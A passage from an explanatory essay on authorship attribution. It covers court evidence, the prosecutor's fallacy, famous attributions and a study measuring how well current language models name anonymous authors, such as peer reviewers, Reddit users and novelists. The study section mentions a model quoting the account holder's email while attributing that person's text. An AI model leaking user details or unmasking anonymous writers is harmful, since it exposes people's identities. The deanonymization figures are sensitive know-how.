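No jury ever weighed the argument. In 2013 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the suit as a fraud on the court, and Selznick notes that the judge relied on the linguist's declaration. The judge also had far stronger evidence, because investigators had found what appeared to be the original contract on Ceglia's computer, and it did not mention Facebook. The district court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. McMenamin's conclusion was very probably right, but the other evidence was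 so strong that the case is a poor test of how reliable his method is.

### A chart that looked like proof

English courts had already heard evidence from a method that looked much more scientific, the cumulative sum technique, or cusum. Its promoter, Andrew Morton, was a Scottish minister who had studied the authorship of ancient Greek texts. He claimed that it could tell whether one person had written the whole of a short text. Defence lawyers wanted such a test for disputed confessions because they suspected the police of adding sentences.

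The analyst begins with the number of words in each sentence, subtracts the average, and keeps a running total of the differences. The analyst then does the same for a supposedly unconscious habit, such as the number of words in each sentence that have two or three letters or begin with a vowel. Here is an invented example:

| Sentence | Words | Running total of differences from 14 | Habit words | Running total of differences from 7 |
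|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | +4 | 10 | +2 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The second running total is always half the first, so the two lines coincide when drawn to suitable scales. According to the theory, this happens when one person wrote everything. If someone else had inserted a sentence with a different share of habit words, the lines would separate at that point.

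Long sentences contain more short words whoever writes them, so the lines on the chart tend to rise and fall together in any text. Small gaps also appear in texts by a single author, because nobody uses the same share of short words in every sentence. Analysts judged by eye whether a gap was large enough to matter, and they could make it look larger or smaller by changing the chart's scale.

Lawyers used cusum evidence in the Court of Appeal in London in July 1991 and at a trial in Leicester that November. The evidence included charts but no established error rate. Independent researchers, including the psychologist David Canter in 1992 and the document examiner R. A. Hardcastle in 1993, tested the technique and found it unreliable. Anthony Sanford and colleagues reported in 1994 that the habits it relied on were not consistent within one person's writing, contrary to its main assumption.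 According to later histories of stylometry, Morton was also tested on British television in 1993, and cusum did not distinguish the writing of England's Lord Chief Justice from that of a convicted criminal. The technique then largely disappeared from the courts.

The tests that discredited cusum needed only texts by known authors and a little time, and someone could have run them before any court heard the evidence. If a judge had asked Daubert's questions about testing and error rates, the answers would have shown that this testing was missing.

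### One in twelve million

Even an accurate measurement can mislead jurors who misunderstand what it measures. The standard example is *People v. Collins*, a robbery case that didn't involve writing. In Los Angeles in 1964, someone pushed an elderly woman to the ground in an alley and stole her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who ran from the alley and a Black man with a beard and moustache who drove her away in a partly yellow car. The police arrested a married couple who matched the description.

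At the trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied his own figures:

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
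| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product of the probabilities was 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple. Only the husband appealed, and the California Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1968.

The court found that the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures. The characteristics were also not independent, since most men with beards have moustaches, and multiplying the probabilities of overlapping characteristics makes a combination look rarer than it is. Stylistic evidence can be exaggerated in the same way, as happened with LambdaG's raw scores. A writer who drops one apostrophe will probably drop others, so counting each one as independent evidence makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

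The court's other objection would apply even if 1 in 12 million were correct. That figure is the chance that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description, not the chance that a couple who fit it are innocent. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy, a name William Thompson and Edward Schumann gave it in 1987.

To show the difference, the court imagined a population of 12 million couples, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description. On average one couple will fit, but the probability is 36.8% that none will, 36.8% that exactly one will, and 26.4% that two or more will. The witnesses had seen one such couple, which rules out the first possibility, so the probability that there is at least one more is 26.4 ÷ (36.8 + 26.4), or about 42%. The jury had heard a figure that sounded like near certainty, but on the same assumptions there was a substantial chance that another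 couple fitted the description.

The chance of a second matching couple depends heavily on the size of the population. With one million couples, the same calculation puts it at about 4%. A jury therefore needs some idea of how many other people could have done it. Likelihood ratios are easy to misread in the same way, because "the letters are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote them" sounds much like "the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to have written them than not".

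### Donald Foster's three famous attributions

Donald Foster, a professor of English at Vassar College, helped make attribution by style famous in America. In January 1996, the novel *Primary Colors*, a thinly disguised account of Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, appeared anonymously. *New York* magazine asked Foster to compare it with writing by people journalists suspected of being its author. He named Joe Klein, a political columnist at *Newsweek*. For five months Klein denied that he had written the novel, then admitted it after the *Washington Post* published an analysis of handwritten notes on a manuscript.

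Identifying Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors* by his style was a success, but there were fairly few plausible candidates. The author had to know the campaign from the inside and write well, and Klein was already a suspect. David Kusnet, a former Clinton speechwriter, had also picked him out by his style.

Foster's other major attribution turned out to be wrong. *A Funeral Elegy*, a 578-line poem from 1612 in memory of a murdered Devon gentleman, identifies its author only by the initials W.S. In a 1989 book, Foster argued cautiously that Shakespeare wrote it. By the mid-1990s he was much more confident, relying partly on a database of rare words in Shakespeare's plays, and three American publishers added the poem to their collected editions of Shakespeare. Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza built a set of statistical tests from Shakespeare's known work and reported that the elegy failed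 many of them.

In 2002 the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat showed that the poem closely resembled the work of John Ford, a younger playwright from Devon. Brian Vickers argued at length for Ford in a book the same year. Foster publicly conceded the point within weeks of Monsarrat's article. The resemblances to Shakespeare he had found were real, but Ford's writing explained them better. The initials had also encouraged everyone to look for a W.S., which excluded Ford, who now seems to have written the poem.

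Foster also worked on criminal cases. In 1997 he wrote to the mother of a murdered child in Colorado that he was certain she was innocent, and the next year he told the police that she had written the ransom note. Prosecutors never charged her, and the district attorney formally cleared her in 2008.

Foster advised the FBI on the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. In October 2003 he published an article in *Vanity Fair* that pointed towards Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist whom the government had publicly called a "person of interest". *Reader's Digest* printed a condensed version. Much of the argument had little to do with style. Foster compared Hatfill's movements with the postmarks on hoax letters and discussed an unpublished novel by Hatfill about a biological attack. A judge following Van Wyk would have excluded such material from a linguist's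 testimony, but no equivalent rule applies to magazines.

Hatfill sued Foster, Vassar and the publishers for defamation. The parties settled in 2007 on undisclosed terms, and Foster and Condé Nast, which publishes *Vanity Fair*, retracted any implication that Hatfill had carried out the attacks. In 2008 the Justice Department agreed to pay Hatfill about $5.8 million in a separate case and cleared him. By then investigators had concluded that another scientist was responsible, but he died before prosecutors could charge him.

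Nobody could calculate Foster's error rate from these few famous cases, because he worked on many others. Still, someone who had seen only the *Primary Colors* result would have trusted him too much in 2003. His confidence was also a poor guide to whether he was right, since he was sure about Shakespeare and sure of two opposite conclusions about the ransom note.

### What a tip is worth

The crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* came out in April 2013 under the name Robert Galbraith, supposedly a former military policeman. That July, a journalist at the *Sunday Times* received an anonymous tip on Twitter that the author was J. K. Rowling. The newspaper then noticed that Galbraith and Rowling had the same agent and publisher, and asked two academics to compare the writing.

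One of them, the computer scientist Patrick Juola, used Rowling's novel *The Casual Vacancy* and one book each by the British crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He compared word lengths, the most common words, pairs of neighbouring words and short sequences of characters. Rowling was the most consistent match, though not the closest on every measure. Juola described the result as suggestive but not proof. When the newspaper asked Rowling's representatives, she confirmed that she was Galbraith.

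The tip contributed more to identifying Rowling than the stylistic analysis did, though people often credit a computer with unmasking her. To use invented figures, suppose the tip and the shared agent had already made it 50% likely that Rowling wrote the novel, and that its style was 10 times as likely if she wrote it as if anyone else did. The odds that she wrote it would then be 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Without the tip, she might have been one of 1,000 equally likely novelists, and the same stylistic evidence would have given odds of 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Juola's result was therefore useful to a newspaper that already suspected Rowling, but would have been nearly useless without a suspect.

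The Unabomber investigation had the same structure. Selznick recounts that the bomber's anonymous manifesto contained the unusual phrase "you can't eat your cake and have it too". Ted Kaczynski's brother gave the FBI some of Kaczynski's writing, which contained a nearly identical phrase. The brother's suspicion narrowed the search from millions of people to one, and the phrase then strengthened the case against Kaczynski.

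### Who is Satoshi Nakamoto?

Nobody has supplied a comparable tip about Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. In 2014 students at Aston University's centre for forensic linguistics compared the paper that introduced bitcoin with writing by eleven candidates. They reported that one, an American computer scientist, was by far the closest match, but he denied being Nakamoto. The candidates came from press and internet speculation, so the true author may not have been among them.

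The journalist John Carreyrou reached a different answer in the *New York Times* in 2026. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that he named a 55-year-old British computer scientist based on real-world coincidences and linguistic evidence. This man also denies it. Carreyrou had tried computerised stylometry but found the results unsatisfactory, so he compared vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings by hand.

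The change of method weakens the stylistic evidence. An investigator who tries a new comparison after a disappointing first result has more chances to find a match by accident, and one who already has a suspect will tend to notice the habits that fit. Tens of millions of people use British spelling, so it narrows the field only a little. An odd hyphenation mistake is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how many other programmers of the time made it. Unless Nakamoto was a group, at least one of the two attributions is wrong, and no one can check either against a known answer as the *Sunday Times* could with Rowling.

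### When the expert is a chatbot

Carreyrou at least had to explain how he reached his conclusion, whereas a chatbot can produce a name in seconds. Under Rule 702, American evidence law requires an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable, but oddly it does not require this of an ordinary witness who repeats a chatbot's answer. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

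Federal rule-makers proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and opened it to public comment in August 2025. Under the rule, machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet the standards of Rule 702, even without an expert witness. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the response as mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those who replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

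The committee, which Furman chairs, revised the draft in May 2026 to cover only "artificial intelligence". The side offering the evidence would normally have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and independent studies showing a low error rate. According to the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and should usually find it unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its answer. Validation studies could overcome that objection too.

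If applied to authorship, the draft would require much more of a chatbot than Bassler could require of Fitzgerald. Before showing a jury a chatbot's answer about who wrote a threatening letter, a party would need tests showing that the chatbot rarely names the wrong person when given similar letters and a similar range of possible authors.

None of this is law. The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above it declined to act in June 2026 and sent the proposal back for further study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether a rule was needed. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was more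 than three years from taking effect. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Bellin proposes instead that courts extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI, along with its many exceptions for statements they have reason to trust. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, because the other side can't question that person. Furman considers the existing rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. For now, a judge who doubts a chatbot's answer can exclude it under Rule 403, the rule Bassler relied on, if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the answer's value as evidence. To apply that rule well, the judge would need to know how often the chatbot names the wrong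 person.

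## How often do current models name the right author, and whose writing do they recognise?

Desai and colleagues come closest to measuring how often current models name the right person from a text alone. Earlier researchers usually supplied the candidate authors. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) asked models such as GPT-4-turbo which texts in a set had the same author, but never asked them to name that author. On pairs of *Guardian* articles, GPT-4-turbo's precision was 74% when half of the pairs shared an author and 46% when a quarter did.

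### How the test worked

A model trained on a text with the author's name attached could name the author from memory. Desai and colleagues therefore used 18,677 texts that were all private or very recent.

Most were reviews of scientific papers, which scientists usually write anonymously. The largest group was 15,136 unpublished reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé, one of the study's authors, had been program co-chair of the conference. He ran these tests himself so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. Another 398 private reviews came from four of the study's other authors and two doctoral students.

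The public texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They were 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, and 1,258 comments from Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits.

The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names and author biographies but left in citations of the author's own work. The models then had to name an author from the text alone.

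They sent the texts through programming interfaces rather than chat apps, which can pass on details about the user. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Piper guarded against this by having a friend repeat a test on the friend's own computer, and the result was the same.

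For most groups, an answer counted as right only if the name matched exactly. For the ICML reviews, Daumé also accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, which raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 50.2% to 55.5%. Exact matching may therefore have marked some right answers wrong in other groups. For papers, naming any one of the co-authors was enough. For Reddit comments, the right answer was a username, which is often a pseudonym, so a correct answer identifies an account but not necessarily a person's real name.

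### How often the answers were right

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding the few texts on which a model refused to answer. Argon is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Sol is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek is V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
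| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 did best in every group. It came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5 and named the right author of almost twice as many Reddit comments, so figures like these go out of date quickly.

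Fable named the right reviewer for the ICML reviews more than half the time without any writing samples, which is remarkable by the standards of stylometry. Narayanan and colleagues' program had writing samples from all 100,000 candidates and picked the right blog 20% of the time, though the texts are too different for a fair comparison. Fable still failed to name the right reviewer for about 6,700 reviews.

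On the public texts, most answers were wrong. Fable was right 27% of the time across the four public groups, Opus 17%, Argon 15%, Sol 11% and DeepSeek 5%. Some of the wrong answers were just "anonymous", but most named somebody else. In a follow-up with 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, Fable gave 922 names, and 607 (66%) were wrong. That sample included unusually many writers the model recognises easily, so the proportion of wrong names would probably be higher in the full collection.

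The scores are low partly because people now use chatbots to write their reviews. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 public reviews. Fable named the listed reviewer for 3.5% of the flagged reviews and 39.3% of the rest. Excluding all public texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written raises Fable's accuracy across the four groups to only about 36%.

Short texts were harder to attribute, as they are for stylometry. Fable named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Among the 398 private reviews, it named the right author for 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Length may not fully explain this gap, because only two people wrote the meta-reviews.

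Those 398 reviews would be weak evidence by themselves. According to the paper's first version, quoted in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026), the private reviews came from only six writers. The two most senior wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews. Opus named these two correctly 66% of the time and the other four 23%, so a different mix of writers would have given a very different average. The researchers later added the ICML reviews, which came from 3,342 people, and Fable's accuracy was almost the same.

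### Whose writing the models recognise

Prominence made an even larger difference among fiction writers. Desai and colleagues measured prominence by the number of ratings an author's books had on Goodreads, a website where readers review books.

| Author's Goodreads ratings | Stories | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Under 100 | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 to 999 | 34 | 24% | 9% |
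| 1,000 to 10,000 | 28 | 50% | 21% |
| Over 10,000 | 34 | 100% | 91% |

Fable attributed 66 stories correctly, and 34 of those were by the 24 authors in the last row. It was right on 19% of the other 172 stories. The overall figure of 32% therefore depends heavily on how many well-known writers the researchers included. A teacher who pasted in stories by unpublished students should expect accuracy closer to that in the first row.

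The 100% in the last row measures recall, so Fable could still be wrong on some occasions when it gives a famous name. A model that answered "Stephen King" to every question would recognise all of King's stories and be wrong about nearly everyone else's.

Models can also recognise people who aren't famous. Fable identified 2% of Reddit comments from accounts that had not posted in the same subreddit over a one-year period, 13% from accounts with 1 to 50 posts and comments there, and 69% from accounts with more than 500. A subreddit's busiest members are little known outside it, but they have written a lot of text for a model to learn from.

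The subject of the forum mattered too. Fable named the right account for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when they collect training data, because that text helps models write code. Outsiders can't check this, since the companies don't publish the data.

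Fable's accuracy on Reddit falls from 31% to 24% if every account counts equally, because it recognises active users more often and they contribute more of the comments. It identified 26% of the accounts at least once. Even these figures may be too high for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers used only comments of at least 200 words, from 32 subreddits chosen for their long posts.

Piper found the same limit in informal tests. Claude Opus 4.7 could not name friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, both of whom had more writing online. Semafor also reports that Claude could not identify people without published writing under their real names.

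### Asking the models whom they know

Goodreads ratings and post counts are indirect measures of how much of a person's writing a model has learned from. Desai and colleagues also tried a more direct measure, which was to ask the model how familiar it was with the person, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). They did this in a separate conversation, giving the model only a name or username. They asked twice and averaged the answers.

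The answers to this question predicted success well. Fable named the right reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus and Argon named the right author for 1% to 4% of texts by writers they rated 0 and for around 60% of texts by writers they rated 3. About 90% of Opus's right answers were for writers it rated 1.5 or higher, although these writers produced only 45% of the texts.

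On Reddit, the researchers could compare the rating directly with how often people posted. In a random pair of accounts, one that Opus identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time, counting ties as half, but the higher post count only 78% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The rating also helped predict which accounts Opus identified among those that posted about equally often. In these groups, Opus identified between 17% and 56% of the accounts it rated as familiar, and at most 14% of the rest.

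Academic standing was a poor predictor of which ICML reviewers Fable could identify. Fable's success had a correlation of only 0.11 with a reviewer's citation count and 0.13 with their number of papers, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The best outside measure was how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text, and its correlation was only 0.31.

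The rating probably does better because it comes from the model making the guess. A post count measures how much someone wrote, but not how much of it the company collected or how much the model retained. The rating should reflect both. It also works across companies. Opus named the right author for 35% of public reviews by people whom Google's Argon rated as familiar, and for 4.5% of the rest. This suggests that the rating reflects the training data and not a quirk of one model.

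A low rating doesn't guarantee anonymity, though. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Argon attributed correctly, 70 came from accounts that it rated below 1.5. The rating also can't be used to check a particular guess, such as who wrote an unsigned letter, because the researchers had to know the real author to obtain it.

Longer reasoning helped most with authors who were slightly familiar to the models. The test used 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable identified about 90% of comments from very familiar accounts, however long it reasoned. For slightly familiar accounts, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though this result rests on 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Longer reasoning seems to help a model retrieve partial knowledge of an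 author, but it can do little without that knowledge.

### Asking the same question again

If wrong names were random slips, taking the most common answer from several runs would remove many of them. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on the Reddit comments to see how much its answers varied. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. The table covers the 1,240 comments for which all five runs gave a valid answer.

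| Result over five runs | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 310 | 25.0% |
| Right one to four times | 146 | 11.8% |
| Wrong every time | 784 | 63.2% |

Voting among these answers could not have produced the right name for the 784 comments in the last row. Most of the errors were on comments by people the model didn't know. It named the right author all five times for 93% of comments from accounts it rated 3, but for only 0.4% of comments from accounts it rated 0.

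The individual guesses were much less stable than the overall score. Fable gave the same answer in all five runs for only 404 comments, or about a third. Of those answers, 310 (77%) were correct, compared with about 30% of single answers. Agreement across runs is therefore a useful sign, but Fable gave the same wrong answer every time for the other 94 comments, and repeating the question to check those answers would have made someone more confident in a false attribution.

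### Are the models only guessing from memory or topic?

The private reviews are the best evidence that the models did not depend on having seen the texts before. The conference never released the ICML reviews, so no model could have learned who wrote them, yet Fable was right more often on these than on any of the public groups. Opus came out before any of the public texts appeared, and it still named the right author for 17% of the Reddit comments. Fable's public results are slightly less secure. Its main training data ends in June 2026, but Anthropic released it in November, and later stages of training could in principle have included newer text.

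Guessing from the topic is harder to rule out. Few people work on any narrow scientific problem, so a model might name a paper's author without recognising the writing. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus only part of the information about 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written. Opus named two researchers for each paper, and the answer counted as correct if either was a co-author.

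| What Opus saw | Share of papers for which it named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

Opus could rarely name the author from keywords alone, but the title and abstract provided much of the full text's advantage. The comparison is imperfect because an abstract also contains a sample of the authors' prose, and the full text contains citations that can point to its authors. The researchers also changed the question for the shorter inputs, asking who worked on the problem and telling Opus that they weren't asking who wrote the paper. Knowledge of the field therefore probably explains much of the success at identifying who wrote a paper.

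The result was clearer for reviews. Opus correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Dozens of specialists might review a given paper, so its topic narrows the candidates but doesn't identify the reviewer.

A review can still contain strong clues unrelated to style. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", and Fable named the right person by combining this with the reviewer's specialist argument and British spelling. Self-citations are another clue. Fable named the right reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that did not. The 106 reviews with such a citation, out of 1,559, accounted for about a quarter of Fable's correct answers. Desai and colleagues cite Hill and Provost, who in 2003 identified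 authors 40% to 45% of the time from citations alone.

Another experiment helps separate the effects of wording and content. The researchers had Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus who had written the new versions. If Opus had relied on content alone, rewriting should have made little difference to its answers.

| Texts | Opus 5.5 on the original | Opus 5.5 on the rewritten text |
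|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting private reviews cut Opus's accuracy by more than half, so the original wording mattered a great deal, though some of the loss could be because the rewrites dropped small details that gave the reviewer away. Rewriting papers reduced its accuracy very little, which fits the evidence that it identifies their authors largely by subject.

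The models' own explanations are less useful for settling the question, because they usually mention both style and content. When Fable correctly attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates, for example, it cited the fragmentary sentences and menacing speech without quotation marks, as well as the story's themes. On the ICML reviews, Fable was right more often when its explanation discussed technical reasoning or earlier research than when it described features any review might have, such as format.

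Piper thought the models chose a name first and then made up the nonsensical reasons they gave her. Desai and colleagues found fewer obvious falsehoods. They extracted factual claims from four other models' explanations of 2,000 ICML reviews and had Argon check them using Google Search. Argon found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But a true claim about a researcher may not be why the model named that researcher, and a model can also make true claims about someone it named wrongly.

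The models do rely on memory in the sense that they have learned what particular people write about and how. To show this, the researchers gave Opus only a username and a subreddit and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then gave each imitation back to Opus and asked who had written it. Among the 166 accounts that Opus rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, it named the imitated account at least once for 74 (45%). It never did so for the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified from real comments. These attributions were all false, because Opus had written the comments itself.

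## When models name the wrong author, do they favour famous people?

Fame bias would show in how often models attribute texts to famous people who didn't write them. Models recognise well-known writers far more often than obscure ones, but that difference isn't enough to establish the bias. Results from several related tasks suggest that models default to well-known names when they are unsure, but none shows how strongly they do so when naming the author of an unsigned text.

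### Why accuracy can't settle it

Suppose two models each read 100 stories, ten by famous novelists and 90 by little-known writers. Both name the right author for all ten famous novelists' stories and for nine of the others. When model A is wrong, it always names another little-known writer. Model B names a famous novelist for 60 of the 81 stories it gets wrong.

| | Right on famous authors' stories | Right on the other stories | Famous names given | Share of famous names that are right |
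|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 10% | 10 | 100% |
| Model B | 100% | 10% | 70 | 14% |

Only model B has fame bias, but measuring accuracy by fame would give the same result for both models. Fable 5.2's scores on stories rose steeply with the author's fame, but this doesn't show whether it favours famous people when it guesses wrong. The same limit applies to a 2025 finding that Desai and colleagues cite from two studies of older models, *On the limitations of large language models (LLMs)* by Adewumi and colleagues and *Looking for the inner music* by Hicke and Mimno. Those models could identify famous authors from text alone but struggled with less popular writers.

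Comparing the fame of the wrongly named people with that of the true authors can mislead. Models make most of their mistakes on texts by people they haven't learned about, and they can only name people they have. So the people they name wrongly will tend to be better known than the true authors, even if a model picks at random from everyone it could name. A fairer test would compare the wrongly named people with others the model has learned about who write the same kind of text, and adjust for how much each person writes. It would also let the model decline to answer, because anyone forced to guess should name a prolific writer, like the columnist in the earlier example.

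Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with the true authors, but do not report the same ratings for the people the models named wrongly. The team could still collect those ratings, but outsiders can't, because the models' guesses about human authors have not been released.

### Which company's model wrote this?

The same study includes a test in which the wrong names are easy to count. Desai and colleagues had 34 language models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from shared prompts. They then asked the five models that had guessed human authors to name the AI model that wrote each text, again without a list of candidates.

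Fable named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. The next table shows how often each model gave a name and how often that name was right.

| Model guessing | Named Anthropic (wrote 299 texts) | Named OpenAI (wrote 300 texts) | Named a company outside the big three (wrote 1,569 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
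| Fable 5.2 | 587 times, 51% right | 776 times, 39% right | 694 times, 79% right |
| Opus 5.5 | 689 times, 42% right | 886 times, 33% right | 409 times, 76% right |
| Argon | 816 times, 36% right | 894 times, 34% right | 326 times, 58% right |
| Sol | 555 times, 37% right | 1,808 times, 14% right | 14 times, 21% right |
| DeepSeek | 1,074 times, 17% right | 1,441 times, 6% right | 14 times, 14% right |

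Every model named Anthropic and OpenAI far more often than their share of the texts justified. Fable failed to name the right company for about 1,020 texts, and it attributed about 770 of those to Anthropic or OpenAI. If it had spread its mistakes evenly over the ten wrong companies, those two would have received about 200.

Fable named companies outside the big three less than half as often as they were the correct answer, but 79% of those guesses were right. So in this test, Fable's guess was much weaker evidence of who wrote the text when it named a famous company than when it named an obscure one.

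The habit also inflates a model's accuracy on texts from famous companies. Sol answered "OpenAI" for 71% of all the texts, so it was bound to be right about most of those OpenAI's models wrote. It correctly identified 83% of them, but only one in seven of its "OpenAI" answers was correct.

A bias towards a model's own maker doesn't explain the pattern. Google's Argon named OpenAI and Anthropic each more often than Google, and DeepSeek's model recognised no texts from its own company.

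### Imitation, ignorance or a sensible prior?

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable guesses from the style of the text. AI companies can train a model on the output of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, and the new model may pick up the rival's style. Desai and colleagues found that Fable recognised 93% of the texts from Kimi K2.5, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, and 77% of those from its successor in April. It recognised none from Kimi K3, which came out in July. Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Anthropic's Claude. A joint advisory by US agencies says that Moonshot trained K3 on data from a Claude model, so K3 may write like Claude, which would make "Claude" a reasonable answer.

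Desai and colleagues checked this with Burrows' Delta, a measure of stylistic distance, using the 150 most common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. The more a model's style resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more of its texts Fable, Opus and Argon attributed to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. They conclude that most of the wrong answers reflect real similarities in style.

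That conclusion seems too strong. The correlation compares only Claude with GPT, so it helps explain which of the two famous names a model chose. It would be just as high for a model that always picked the closer of the two.

The models' explanations suggest the opposite. For most of the texts by openly released models that they wrongly attributed to Claude, the guessing models cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing. Desai and colleagues infer that the guessing models did not recognise the writer in these cases and instead named a company they knew. The exceptions were texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for which the explanations did mention Claude's traits, such as its dry wit. Explanations are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but results for an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2, support the inference. Opus attributed 88% of Kimi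 K2's texts to Claude, and Argon 93%. Fable correctly named Moonshot for 57% of them, so many of the texts contained enough clues to identify the company, but Opus and Argon missed them and gave a better-known name.

Fable's main training data ends in June 2026, so it had probably seen little or nothing written by Kimi K3. The prompt asked for a name, so Fable had a reason to give one even if it didn't recognise the style.

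Another, more charitable explanation is that the models were using a prior that suits the real world better than the test. Each of the 34 models wrote about 75 texts for the test, but outside it, a few companies probably produce most of the AI-written text that people come across. Suppose OpenAI's models write 20 times as much as those of MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company. If a text fits MiniMax four times better than it fits OpenAI, OpenAI is still five times as likely to be the source. A model that reasoned this way would do well on text from the web and badly on a test where the two companies' models wrote similar amounts. It would look biased only because nobody had told it how the test was put together.

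A sensible prior can't explain everything. Fable identified all of Google's texts, so they must contain strong clues, which should outweigh a moderate prior. But Sol recognised only 32% of them and named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly everything it read. A prior also can't explain why Fable recognised most texts from the models Moonshot released in January and April but none from its July model, since the company's share of the world's text is unlikely to have fallen sharply in three months.

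Imitation, unfamiliarity and a lopsided prior probably all contributed, but the test doesn't show how much each did. It is also an imperfect guide to how models name people. There are only a few dozen AI models to choose from, and two companies can serve as default answers for all of them, whereas no two human authors dominate writing in that way. But most people who write are unfamiliar to models, so models have many more occasions to fall back on a familiar name.

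### When the wrong options are famous

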